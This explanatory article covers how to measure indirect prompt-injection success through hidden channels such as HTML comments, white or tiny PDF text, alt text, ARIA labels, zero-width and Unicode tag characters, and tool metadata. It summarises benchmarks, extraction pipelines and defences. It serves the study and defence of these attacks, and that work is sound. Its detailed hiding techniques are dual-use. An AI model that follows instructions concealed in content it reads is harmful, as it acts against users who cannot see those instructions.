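# Measuring the success of indirect prompt injection through hidden data channels

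## What is a hidden-channel prompt injection, and what does its success rate measure?

A prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker's text adds to or replaces the model's intended instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types this text into the system. An indirect injection is planted in outside content that the system reads while doing a user's task, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. A hidden-channel injection is an indirect injection in a part of the content that people do not normally see but software can extract.

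A summariser is a program that passes a web page to a language model and returns a short version. Suppose a user asks one to condense a page about growing tomatoes, and someone has added an HTML comment to the page's source code requesting that any summary include the word "quartz". Browsers do not display comments, so the user sees only advice on soil and watering. If the summary contains "quartz", the injection has worked. The word would not normally appear in a text about tomatoes, so it makes a good canary, a harmless marker string whose appearance in the output shows that the hidden text had an effect.

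### Why a model can take data for an instruction

The summariser's program joins the developer's instruction to summarise with the text of the page. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the input in a slot whose contents the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

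Developers use role tags to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, such as a fetched web page, and the model should not treat tool text as commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. When they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, style affected its scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that assigned them to the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70%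 where it measured the most. On this account, a comment phrased like a user's request is more likely to succeed than one phrased like a gardening note, even when both are in the same place on the tomato page.

### Early cases and the first benchmark

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, says that his team first called the weakness "command injection" and that the programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the current name shortly afterwards. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) then introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval, the step in which a system fetches outside text for its model, blurs the line between data and instructions, and they tested this on Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, in the sidebar of the Edge browser. Instructions on the open page affected the chatbot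 even when the user could not see them. In their demonstration, *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, the user only had to chat with Bing while the prepared site was open. Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) linked to the work on 1 March. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* described the hidden text as 0-point type.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that in the same month, a researcher named Riedl put white text on his personal web page and caused Bing to return false information about him. Later in 2023, job applicants were adding white text to their CVs. The technique has lasted, and in 2025 Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* reported a demonstration against ChatGPT that used a shared document with 300 words of white, size-one text.

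A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often, so researchers built benchmarks to measure success rates. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) present BIPIA as the first benchmark for indirect injection. It combines five user tasks (questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, plus summarisation) with 250 attacker goals, and places each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the outside content. All 25 models they tested followed some injections, and GPT-4 did so in 31.0% of cases overall. Those models have long been superseded, so the percentages don't describe current ones. BIPIA varied the task, the type of attack and the position, but not the channel, so its results cannot show whether an instruction hidden in a comment works better than one hidden in white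 text.

### Five parts that can each change the result

An injection test has five parts that a tester can vary separately. The *user task* is the legitimate request, in this case to summarise the page. The *host document* is the page about tomatoes. The *channel* is the place and format that carry the instruction, here an HTML comment. The *payload* is the wording of the instruction. The *objective* is what the attacker wants the system to output or do, which in this example is to print "quartz".

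Changing the user task can change the payload's meaning as well as its effect. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line about sending a completed report to an address. That line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. If the tomato grower asked for a list of everything in the page's source, including comments, "quartz" would belong in a correct answer. Smaller changes to the task can also affect the success rate. In BIPIA, GPT-4's rate was 15.2% for questions about emails and 39.2% for summaries. Yi and colleagues suspect this is because the user's question came after the outside content in their question tasks, whereas nothing followed that content in the summary task.

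The host document determines how much other text surrounds the payload and whether the model can process the page at all. A long page may exceed the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in. The channel determines whether the payload reaches the model and what clues to its origin arrive with it. For example, a summariser that discards HTML comments will never pass on a payload hidden in one. The payload's wording can also affect the success rate, so two testers who both use HTML comments and both try to elicit the word "quartz" may get different rates because one wrote a curt note and the other a polite request.

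Injections that require a large departure from the user's task, such as sending an unrequested email, meet more resistance than those that require a small one, such as adding a stray word to a summary. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working with simulated tools, on which the attack success rate against the model GPT-5.6-Luna was zero without any added defence. They had another model rewrite each case so that the injection stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an answer or tool call but not the choice of tool. The attack success rate rose to 17.5%, or seven cases in 40. Because the rewriting could alter the payload, the objective and the user task together, the experiment does not show which change caused the increase, but it is evidence that the original zero depended on the test cases as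 well as the model.

Names for the parts of an injection vary between papers. McHugh lists seven components: carrier, delivery vector, concealment, context-break (the part that marks off the payload from the text before it), privilege escalation, payload and return channel (the route by which results get back to the attacker). In a résumé with white text, the carrier is the résumé (the host document) and the concealment is the white rendering (the channel). Other authors call the channel the carrier. McHugh also separates intent from wording, as the distinction between objective and payload does, because many different sentences can lead a model to the same action.

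### Hidden from whom?

An HTML comment doesn't appear in a browser window, but anyone who opens the page's source can see it. Chang and colleagues therefore define visibility relative to a stated inspection view, which includes any assistive technology the person uses. For example, a screen reader reads aloud an image description that a sighted reader of the tomato page wouldn't see. Similarly, some programs display metadata that others hide. An encoded string on the screen counts as visible even though few people could decode it, because visibility depends on whether the view shows an instruction, not on whether a reviewer understands it.

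Visibility is one of nine two-way distinctions in their taxonomy. The others are whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack comes in one piece or several, whether a person could understand it once exposed, whether it depends on a condition, whether it aims to change the agent's stored state, whether it stays on the user's topic, whether it targets the choice of actions or only their content, and whether it leaves the user's task intact. These distinctions allow 512 combinations, but the taxonomy labels comments, white text and invisible characters all as "hidden", so comparing channels requires a finer division.

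*CrackedPDFs* (2026) treats hidden prompts as a mismatch between what a document displays and what software extracts from it. The main types of channel differ in how they create this mismatch.

| Channel family | What a person sees | What software may extract |
|---|---|---|
| Styling that hides text on a web page | Nothing, or an object that covers the text | The full text, which remains in the page's code |
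| Comments in markup | Nothing in the rendered page | The comment, if the tool keeps comments |
| Alt text and accessibility labels | Usually nothing; a screen reader can speak them | The text of the label |
| Document and image metadata | Nothing in the page or picture itself | Fields such as title, author or description |
| White or tiny PDF text | Blank space or a thin line | Ordinary characters, without colour or size |
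| Invisible Unicode characters | Nothing, or normal-looking text | Character codes that some models can interpret |
| Text hidden in images | A picture with no noticeable writing | Words that an image-reading model may recognise |

Comments are an easy place to hide text because they attract no notice. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the code-hosting site GitHub, points out that browsers never render them and legitimate authors use them everywhere. Manipulated fonts, which Murray also lists, don't fit the table well because the person may see one set of words while the software extracts another.

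The last column uses "may" because extraction depends on the tool. For example, Murray describes text in a switched-off PDF layer. The common converter pdftotext ignores this text, but it reached ChatGPT when he gave ChatGPT the file.

Researchers have used automated tests to decide whether text is hidden. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, loaded pages in a Chrome browser, found the element that contained the instruction and checked its size, position and contrast, and whether anything covered it. They counted text as non-visible if its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, which can include pale but legible text. Murray rendered the relevant region of a document as an image, ran text recognition on it and compared the result with the extracted text. He counted words that appeared only in the extracted text as hidden. The recognition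 software could read near-white letters on white that people cannot, so he blurred low-contrast regions first. Either test can misclassify borderline text, and two studies of "hidden text" may have defined it differently.

### What the success rate leaves open

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For one stated combination of user task, host document, channel, payload and objective,

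**ASR = valid runs that meet the objective ÷ all valid runs**

where a run is one complete pass through the user task with the payload in place. If "quartz" appears in 12 of 200 valid summaries, the ASR is 6%. The division is trivial, but three choices behind it can move the result a long way.

The success rate depends partly on which runs count as valid. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 injections, taken from real web pages, in four representations and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw server response. But 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text runs. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate to about 1.4% and leaves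 the plain-text rate at 3.9%, so part of the gap comes from counting runs that failed. Testers must also decide whether to count runs in which the parser removed the payload before the model could read it. The rate describes the whole system if those runs are included, but only the model's response to payloads that reach it if they are excluded.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. Suppose the tomato page produces "quartz" in 4% of single runs. An attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, about 34%. For the same system, a paper could therefore report 34% if it counts a case as a success when any of ten tries works, or 4% if it averages over single tries.

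The success rate also depends on the criterion for success. A search for "quartz" would count an attack as successful even if the summary only warned the user about a hidden request for that word and declined to follow it. Treating every warning as a failed attack would also be wrong, because Khodayari and colleagues found six runs in which the model identified the injection and complied anyway.

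A pooled rate also depends on how the tasks are weighted. BIPIA's overall ASR weights each task by its number of examples. For OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B, one of the older models, this gives 15.5%, while a plain average of the five task rates gives 19.5%.

A success rate pooled across hidden channels can't be used to rank them. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built web pages with eight hiding techniques, assigned one technique at random to each page, and judged by hand whether the summary showed the injection's influence. Llama 4 Scout followed 41 of 140 injections (29.3%) and Gemma 9B IT followed 22 (15.7%). Llama's successes included 17 with meta tags, 12 with comments, 10 with transparent text and 2 with hidden scripts. These counts don't show that meta tags work best, because random assignment may have given the techniques different numbers of pages.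 An even split would give each technique only 17 or 18 pages, so a few more or fewer would change its success rate considerably. The techniques were also tested on different pages, without matched payloads. The order was different for Gemma, with transparent text first at 9 successes.

Differences in payloads alone can make equally effective channels appear to have very different success rates. Suppose that in both comments and alt text, a strongly worded payload succeeds 40% of the time and a weak one 10%. A benchmark that puts the strong payload in 80% of its comments and 20% of its alt texts, and the weak one in the rest, will report 34% for comments and 16% for alt text. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that an ASR over an underspecified mix of attacks does not allow a fair comparison of defences. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined consist largely of visible injections, and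 hidden ones come mainly from benchmarks built to study them. A higher ASR on one of these specialised benchmarks than on a general one could be due to the hiding, but it could equally be due to differences in tasks, payloads or objectives.

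## At which steps can a hidden instruction be lost?

The HTML comment that asks for "quartz" has to pass through several programs before it can affect a summary, and any of them may discard it. If the word never appears in the summary, the parser may have removed the comment, or the model may have received the comment but not followed it. The success rate is zero either way, but the cause matters to anyone comparing channels or defending against them. Testers can identify the cause only if they record what happened to the comment at each step.

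### The path from file to action

A hidden instruction can be lost at the first step, when the tester writes the payload into a file or page. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which uses invisible characters to mark text, put 130 such characters into a PDF and extracted the text with PyMuPDF, a common PDF library. With one font, 20 of the characters could be extracted and stayed invisible on the page. With another, the file contained only 2. A tester who had built a payload from the missing characters would have recorded a failed attack, even though the payload was never in the file.

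A parser then converts the file to text, or a renderer converts it to an image. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) built Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with a different canary in each place that can hold text, and ran ten widely used extractors on them. Li found 19 places that people cannot see in the default view but at least one extractor reads, and 12 visible places that at least one extractor drops. On PowerPoint files, the extractor markitdown returned text from nine invisible places and Docling from four. The same payload on the same slide could therefore succeed at different rates in two systems that use the same model but different extractors.

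Some systems next clean the text by removing markup, unusual characters or passages that look hidden. Whether a payload gets through can depend on its form as well as its channel. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested 25 constructions that make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. The Kimi K2.6 service kept most hidden paragraphs out of its summaries, but most of the same constructions still changed its answers to specific questions.

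A system that searches many documents also splits the text into chunks and retrieves the ones that best match the user's question. If someone asks how often to water tomatoes and the hidden comment is in a chunk about pests, the model may never receive the comment. A chunk boundary can also cut a payload in two. A summariser that passes the whole page to the model skips this step, but the text must still fit into the model's context window.

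A payload that reaches the model may influence it without achieving the attacker's objective. For example, an agent might draft the attacker's email but stop before sending it. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, measures engagement with an attack separately from completion of the attacker's objective. Agents engaged with pop-up injections 52.4% of the time but met the objective only 17.1% of the time. If every success began with engagement, agents completed about a third of the attacks they engaged with. The stage at which attacks failed also varied by model. GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of pop-ups and met the objective for 42.3%, while GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of attacks in each of the four categories that altered the web page's environment. Pop-ups are visible, so these figures don't estimate rates for hidden channels, but an agent can also abandon a hidden instruction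 partway through.

The log for each run should let someone else find the step at which the payload disappeared.

| Step | What to log |
|---|---|
| File or page | The file itself, and whether its raw contents include the payload |
| Parser or renderer | Name, version and settings, with the full output text or page image |
| Cleaning | The text before and after |
| Splitting and retrieval | Which chunks hold the payload, their rank, and which chunks the system selected |
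| Model context | The exact final input, its length and any truncation |
| Influence on the answer | The full output, including warnings, refusals and attempted tool calls |
| Completed action | The arguments of each tool call, and what the recording stand-in for the real tool received |

Hosted products rarely let a tester see the model's context. Liu and Ming could inspect it directly in Ollama and LM Studio, two applications that run models on the user's own computer, and found the unseen or altered text there for 16 and 17 of their 25 constructions, respectively. If a tester asks a hosted chat product what the document contains and the answer is wrong or missing, the payload may never have arrived, or the model may have received it and not reported it.

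### The success rate as a product

Four events have to happen for an injection to succeed. Call them E (the payload gets through *extraction* and cleaning), R (it is in the text or image that the model *reads*), F (the model *follows* it) and C (the system *completes* the objective). Each can happen only if the previous one has, so

**ASR = P(E) × P(R | E) × P(F | R) × P(C | F)**

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first two factors multiply to give the payload's survival, the share of runs in which it reaches the model.

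Suppose a team tests two channels 1,000 times each. Retrieval always selects whatever the parser passes on, and the system completes every instruction the model follows, so only P(E) and P(F | R) can differ between the channels.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payload reaches the model | 1,000 (100%) | 300 (30%) |
| Model follows it | 100 | 90 |
| Share followed among payloads that arrive | 10% | 30% |
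| ASR | 10% | 9% |

The two channels have similar totals but need different remedies. Every payload in channel A gets past the parser, so a parser that discards the channel would eliminate all 100 successes. In channel B the parser already stops 70% of payloads, and the team should find out what the other 30% have in common, perhaps a file type or a fallback extractor. The model is also three times as likely to follow a payload that reaches it through B, so B is the riskier channel if an earlier step changes. A software update that let every payload through would raise B's success rate from 9% to 30%. A parser change could raise A's rate above 10% only if it also changed how the text looks to the model.

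The formula is the chain rule of probability, so the steps don't need to be independent, but every success must have passed through every step. If "quartz" sometimes appears in summaries of pages with no payload, some apparent successes have another cause. Researchers can check for this with runs on clean files. Liu and Ming made 1,260 such runs, with the construction removed and everything else the same, and none produced the attacker's claim or answer.

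Each factor must also be measured only on the runs that passed the previous step. Suppose a tester plants 100 payloads in short pages and 100 in long pages. All the payloads in short pages survive, and the model follows 40. In the long pages, 20 survive and the model follows one. The ASR is 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. Multiplying the survival rate (120 of 200, or 60%) by the follow rate among surviving payloads (41 of 120, or 34.2%) also gives 20.5%. If the tester instead averages the follow rates for short and long pages, 40% and 5%, the result is 22.5%, and multiplying that by 60% gives 13.5%. The same error can arise when someone takes survival from one study and the follow rate from another, because the files whose payloads survive in the first study may not resemble the files used to measure following in the second.

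Published success rates often cover only part of the chain. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) adds each payload directly to a tool's output and counts a success when the target string appears in the arguments of an action tool, such as one that sends email. The test has no parser that could lose the payload, so a test of this design would report 30% for channel B, not 9%. *Text mode* also skips the parser, because the tester gives the model a text imitation of the channel instead of passing a real file through a real parser (*file mode*). This fixes survival at 100%, which can overstate the success of channels such as hidden Unicode that may be damaged in real files.

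Li used both kinds of test to locate the cause of a failure. The Office files contained false statements or misleading formatting, but no instructions. In one scenario, a compliance report included a hidden claim to hold a security certificate. When Li gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, all three reported the certificate in all ten trials. When Li uploaded the file to complete products, the Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot assistants repeated the claim in all ten trials and ChatGPT in none. Since GPT-5.6 reported the certificate every time it was given the text, ChatGPT probably omitted it because of how the product processed the file. The difference in prompts could also have contributed, because the product test asked for a summary and the direct test asked a specific question.

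Products from the same company also differed. Across all five of Li's scenarios, the attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts, while the agents that did worst relied on standard extraction. Models are probably more likely to repeat a statement in a report than to obey a command in one, so Li's rates are probably higher than the rates for injected instructions. The differences are still informative, because an instruction hidden in the same place would have to reach the model the same way.

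### Which PDF tools pass on hidden text

Some researchers have hidden text in their papers to influence reviewers who delegate the review to a language model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether such text reaches the model. Keuper inserted a sentence above a paper's title in three versions: ordinary black text, white text on a white page, and text too small to notice. Keuper then checked the output text of PyMuPDF and Mistral OCR, a document-reading service, and asked the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini a specific question about the document's content.

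| Tool | Black text | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (web) | Passed on | Passed on | Passed on |
| Gemini (web) | Passed on | Lost | Lost |
| PyMuPDF | Passed on | Passed on | Passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Passed on | Passed on | Passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given an image | Passed on | Lost | Lost |

The black text is a visible control. Without it, Gemini's failure to report white text could have meant that it did not read that part of the page. The results are yes-or-no entries, so they show which tools can pass on hidden text but not how often they do.

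The pattern follows from how a PDF stores text. The file contains drawing instructions that specify the characters and their font, size, colour and position. An extractor that reads these instructions collects the characters and usually ignores their colour, so it extracts white text just as it does black. Optical character recognition (OCR) on an image works from the drawn page, where white letters on a white background produce no difference in the pixels and tiny letters are too small to recognise. Liu and Ming explain that the PDF standard lets drawing and extraction use different information and does not require the results to match. Mistral OCR appears on both sides of the table, which suggests that it uses the embedded text when it receives a PDF, despite its name.

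Gemini's result varied with the access route and the length of the document. In Liu and Ming's tests of Gemini 3 on one-page files, none of the 25 constructions worked through the web chat, but 12 worked through the programming interface. They then added harmless filler pages before the altered page. In the web chat, all 25 constructions still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, probably because the product reads short documents as images and switches to text extraction for long ones, without notifying the user. A tester who used only short PDFs would conclude that Gemini's web chat is immune to white text. Page count and access route therefore belong in the log with the model's name.

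Keuper's main experiment measured a later part of the chain. It converted 1,000 conference submissions to text and placed the injection directly in the prompt, in front of the paper. The model gpt-5-mini gave accepting scores to 54% of papers with no injection, 100% with one that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and 0% with one that did the reverse. Since the injection was always in the prompt, these figures measure only how the model responds to it. Keuper did not run the white-text PDFs through the whole review process, so the end-to-end rate can only be inferred. It is reasonable to combine the two experiments and expect white text to work in a pipeline that uses PyMuPDF, because both put the sentence before the title.

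### Checking that a payload is both hidden and extractable

A hidden-channel test needs evidence that a person looking at the document does not see the payload and that the software extracts it. If the payload is visible, the test measures an ordinary injection, and if the software does not extract it, the payload never reaches the model. The tester can check visibility by rendering the document and extraction by running the same parser as the system under test.

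Murray's detection tool, PhantomLint, combines the two checks by comparing extracted text with OCR output. It examines only the smallest region of the page that contains the suspicious passage, because a visible copy of the same words elsewhere could make hidden text appear visible. PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 of Murray's synthetic documents and at least part of it in all 113 real documents that contained a hidden prompt. It wrongly flagged three of 3,257 accepted papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. OCR had failed on characters from outside the English alphabet in two of them, and on very small text that the authors had deliberately included in the third.

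Murray designed PhantomLint to find attacks, so a team that uses it to validate test files has to adapt it. The tool runs its comparison only on passages that resemble a list of typical injection phrases. A polite request for "quartz" might not match any of them, so the team should apply the comparison directly to its own payload. The low false-alarm rate also depends on this filter, because comparing every passage in every paper would probably turn up many more OCR errors.

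Researchers also need to state which view they use for the rendering check. Li uses the default view of a particular Office application, such as the slide show in PowerPoint, which does not display speaker notes. Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 real presentations, so a file that uses this channel would not look unusual. Liu and Ming used a stricter standard. They rendered each test PDF in ten programs, inspected the pages by eye, and kept a file only if the attacker's text was invisible in all ten.

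*CrackedPDFs* builds these checks into a set of 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contain an injection. The set starts from 4,983 generated one-page documents, such as invoices, notices and worksheets. A base document can have a clean original, an injected version, and a harmless version as a matched control. The injected text is off the page, near the margin or inside the page, and it is drawn in an invisible mode, in tiny type, in white or in low contrast. A filter removed or changed combinations that would have left the text visible.

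To validate each pair, the benchmark's software confirmed that a marker was absent from the benign file and present in the raw contents of the injected one. It ran at least two extraction methods, then rendered the page and used OCR to check that the payload was not visible. OCR can miss a faint line that a person would notice, so a team that reuses the files should also compare images of the injected and benign versions.

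The benchmark measures detection. Its main detector ranked the injected file above its harmless match in all 973 test pairs, but no language model carried out a user task on the files, so the results include no attack success rate. The paired files would suit a test of attack success because the benign version serves as a control for the injected one. However, the benchmark wraps each payload in a fixed marker styled as a system policy, which could affect whether a model follows the instruction. The validation also shows only that some extractors recover the text, and the parser in a particular product might not.

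Tool descriptions, like documents, can look different to people and models. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which AI agents find and use external tools. A tool's supplier sends a name, a description and a list of inputs, which the user sees once on an approval screen and the model then receives at every turn. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways in which a malicious supplier could send instructions to an agent. All eight reached the data that the agent would pass to its model, with the same results across three server libraries. Only one, which used invisible Unicode characters, disappeared when the text was displayed for review. Two others used readable text that arrived only after the user gave approval, one by changing a tool's description and the other by putting the instruction in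 an error message. A careful reader could have found the remaining five on the approval screen, so a benchmark that labelled all eight "hidden" would mislabel those five.

Rashidi's results cover only delivery. No model had the chance to obey or refuse the instructions, so eight out of eight is a survival rate of 100%, not an ASR of 100%. A program also simulated the human view by deleting invisible characters from the text, so the result for the Unicode payload follows almost directly from the method. To find out what users of a particular agent see, a tester would have to capture its actual approval screen and compare it with the text the agent sends to the model.

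## How do success rates differ between hidden channels in web pages and documents?

The most direct way to compare hidden channels is to test them all in the same system. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. The paper's benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, covers five channels in web pages. Two other studies provide narrower evidence, one on web pages that a model summarises and one on white text in PDFs.

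### How OpenRAG-Soc works

The collection contains 6,200 pages styled like social media, each using one of the five channels. A *hidden span* is text that the browser doesn't draw because of the page's styling. *Off-screen CSS* is styling code that moves text outside the visible area. *Alt text* describes an image, and *ARIA labels* name buttons and other parts of a page for screen readers. *Zero-width characters* take up no space on the screen, though papers use this label for two different techniques.

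Every page with a payload has a matching control. Guo and Wei divided the collection into 3,110 pages with hidden or off-screen payloads and 3,090 visible variants. They added harmless pages that contain commands, and about 200 pages that carry text in PDFs or in the title and description fields of SVG images, but give no separate success rates for these additions.

The system splits each page into overlapping chunks, and a retriever selects five of them by default. Guo and Wei used BM25, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, and several dense retrievers, which convert text to vectors and rank chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's. The selected chunks go to one of four language models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3-70B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are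 smaller than today's leading ones. Newer models may follow hidden instructions more or less often and may respond differently to each channel.

In every setting, including the one without other defences, Guo and Wei's prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text, to answer only the user's question and to cite its sources. They therefore measured their "undefended" rates with a simple defence in place, and a system without the first instruction in its prompt might have higher rates.

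Guo and Wei then tested three further defences. HTML cleaning removes or neutralises hidden elements and risky attributes but keeps the visible text. Unicode normalisation removes zero-width characters and replaces some lookalike characters with standard ones. Attribution gating requires a citation in every sentence of the answer and regenerates any sentence that lacks one. A run counts as a successful attack if an automatic judge classifies the model as having followed the injected instruction. Guo and Wei checked the judge against human labels.

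### Which differences between channels are reliable?

The table gives the ASR for each channel as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show how much the rate might have differed if Guo and Wei had drawn a different sample of questions.

| | Hidden spans | Off-screen CSS | Alt text | Zero-width characters | ARIA labels | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
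| Pages | 1,330 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,330 | 980 | 1,240 |
| No added defence | 34.0 (27.0–41.0) | 30.1 (23.2–36.6) | 27.8 (21.0–34.0) | 23.2 (17.5–29.0) | 9.6 (7.2–12.4) | 24.9 (20.3–29.2) |
| HTML cleaning | 12.3 (9.0–15.8) | 9.8 (6.7–13.4) | 11.1 (8.0–14.6) | 23.0 (17.2–28.6) | 9.3 (6.9–11.7) | 13.1 (10.0–16.2) |
| Unicode normalisation | 33.1 (25.5–40.2) | 29.3 (22.3–35.7) | 27.0 (20.4–33.4) | 7.8 (5.4–10.3) | 9.4 (7.0–12.0) | 21.3 (17.0–25.2) |
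| All defences | 5.0 (3.5–6.7) | 4.6 (3.2–6.1) | 4.8 (3.3–6.4) | 4.2 (2.9–5.7) | 5.1 (3.6–6.8) | 4.7 (3.5–6.3) |

Without added defences, injections through ARIA labels succeed clearly less often than those through any other channel. Their interval ends at 12.4%, and the lowest value in any other channel's interval is 17.5%. The other four intervals all overlap, so the table is weak evidence that hidden spans work better than off-screen CSS, or that off-screen CSS works better than alt text.

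Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. Hidden spans and zero-width characters differ by 10.8 points, and if the two estimates are independent, a rough calculation from their intervals puts the difference between about 2 and 20 points. But this is the largest gap among the six possible pairs of those four channels, and the largest of six gaps can easily look substantial by chance. A standard correction for six comparisons widens the range to about −1 to 23 points, which includes zero.

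Guo and Wei do not say how many questions they used for each channel. The interval for hidden spans is about as wide as roughly 180 independent questions would produce, far fewer than the 1,330 pages in that channel. They also do not say which model and retriever produced the rates in the table, or whether the rates combine results from several. They report that changing the chunk size moved the ASR by at most 2.2 points and that the order of the defences was the same across models and retrievers. Neither result shows whether the order of the channels was the same for every model.

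The ARIA rate could also be low because the parser removed many of the payloads before they reached the model. If the parser passed on only 30% of the ARIA payloads, the model must have followed 32% of those it received, and a parser that kept more of them could make ARIA labels about as dangerous as hidden spans. Guo and Wei do not report how many payloads reached the model through each channel, so their results show that ARIA payloads succeeded less often in this system, but not that models are better at resisting them.

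### What the defences reveal about each channel

The results for the defences are more certain than the ranking of the channels. HTML cleaning cut the success rates for hidden spans, off-screen CSS and alt text by 60% to 67%, but barely changed the rate for zero-width characters. Unicode normalisation cut the zero-width rate by 66% and the other rates by less than one point each. Where a defence worked, the intervals before and after it do not overlap.

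Each kind of cleaning reduced attack success only on channels whose form it removes, which suggests that many of the original successes depended on text arriving through those channels. If cleaning had simply made the model more cautious or its answers worse, success should have fallen on every channel. The two kinds of cleaning together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points, so unanswered questions cannot explain the drop in attack success. The defences ranked in the same order when Guo and Wei tested 2,350 real web pages, including with adaptive payloads.

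ARIA labels were again an exception, as neither kind of cleaning changed their success rate by more than 0.3 points. The HTML cleaner may have left the labels in place because they have a legitimate use. Their rate fell to 5.1% only with all the defences, so attribution gating was probably responsible, but Guo and Wei do not give the channel rates for attribution gating alone that would be needed to confirm this.

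Cleaning did not reduce any rate to zero. The rate for hidden spans was still 12.3% after HTML cleaning, even though a model cannot follow a span that the cleaner has removed. The cleaner may have missed some payloads, or the judge may have counted some answers that did not follow the payload. The judge's rate on control pages would help test the second possibility, but Guo and Wei do not report it.

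The channel rates may also combine hidden and visible variants, because the cleaner is designed to keep visible text. Guo and Wei do not say whether they do. If the table covers only hidden variants, the ASR for hidden payloads in hidden spans is 34.0%. Suppose instead that half the hidden-span runs used visible variants, and that cleaning removed every hidden payload and no visible one. The remaining 12.3% would then come entirely from the visible half, which would have an ASR of 24.6%. The hidden half would have started at 43.4%, since the two halves average 34.0%.

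### The missing rates for visible text

Guo and Wei report no success rates for the 3,090 visible variants, so their results don't show whether hiding the text made the attack more or less successful. The 34.0% rate for hidden spans shows that the system can follow text its users don't see. If the same payload succeeded 50% of the time in the body of the page, then hiding it lowered the success rate by 16 points, but if it succeeded 20% of the time, then some feature of the hidden version helped.

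The only figures on visible payloads come from an analysis of attacks that still succeeded after the defences were applied. Of these attacks, 49% used commands in visible body text, 31% used lookalike or zero-width characters inside code, and the other 20% were cases where the user's question resembled the injected task. The 49% is a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often visible payloads succeed. Visible payloads could form the largest group because models follow them more often, because the cleaner leaves them in place, or because the test included more of them.

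To fill the gap, a team would need to report the number of runs and successes for the visible and hidden variants of each channel, and describe what "visible" means in each case. For hidden spans, the natural control is the same text in the same place without the hiding style. Alt text has no obvious control, because a browser doesn't normally display it beside the image, and Guo and Wei do not explain how they made it visible.

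### A changed summary is different from a followed instruction

In Verma and Yadav's test, instructions hidden in HTML using a mixture of eight techniques changed about 29% of Llama 4 Scout's summaries and about 16% of Gemma 9B IT's. The test used 280 static web pages, half clean and half injected, and a browser program extracted both the raw HTML and the rendered text.

The measured outcome also differs from the one in OpenRAG-Soc. Verma and Yadav looked for noticeable changes in the summary, while Guo and Wei's judge checked whether the model had followed an instruction. A summary can change without achieving the attacker's objective. On the tomato page, for example, hidden text that mentions quartz might lead a model to write more about minerals in the soil without using the word the attacker wanted.

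A language model can summarize the same page differently on different runs, so some of the change in a summary may not come from the payload. A tester needs to know how much two summaries of the page without the payload usually differ, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation in wording for the effect of an attack.

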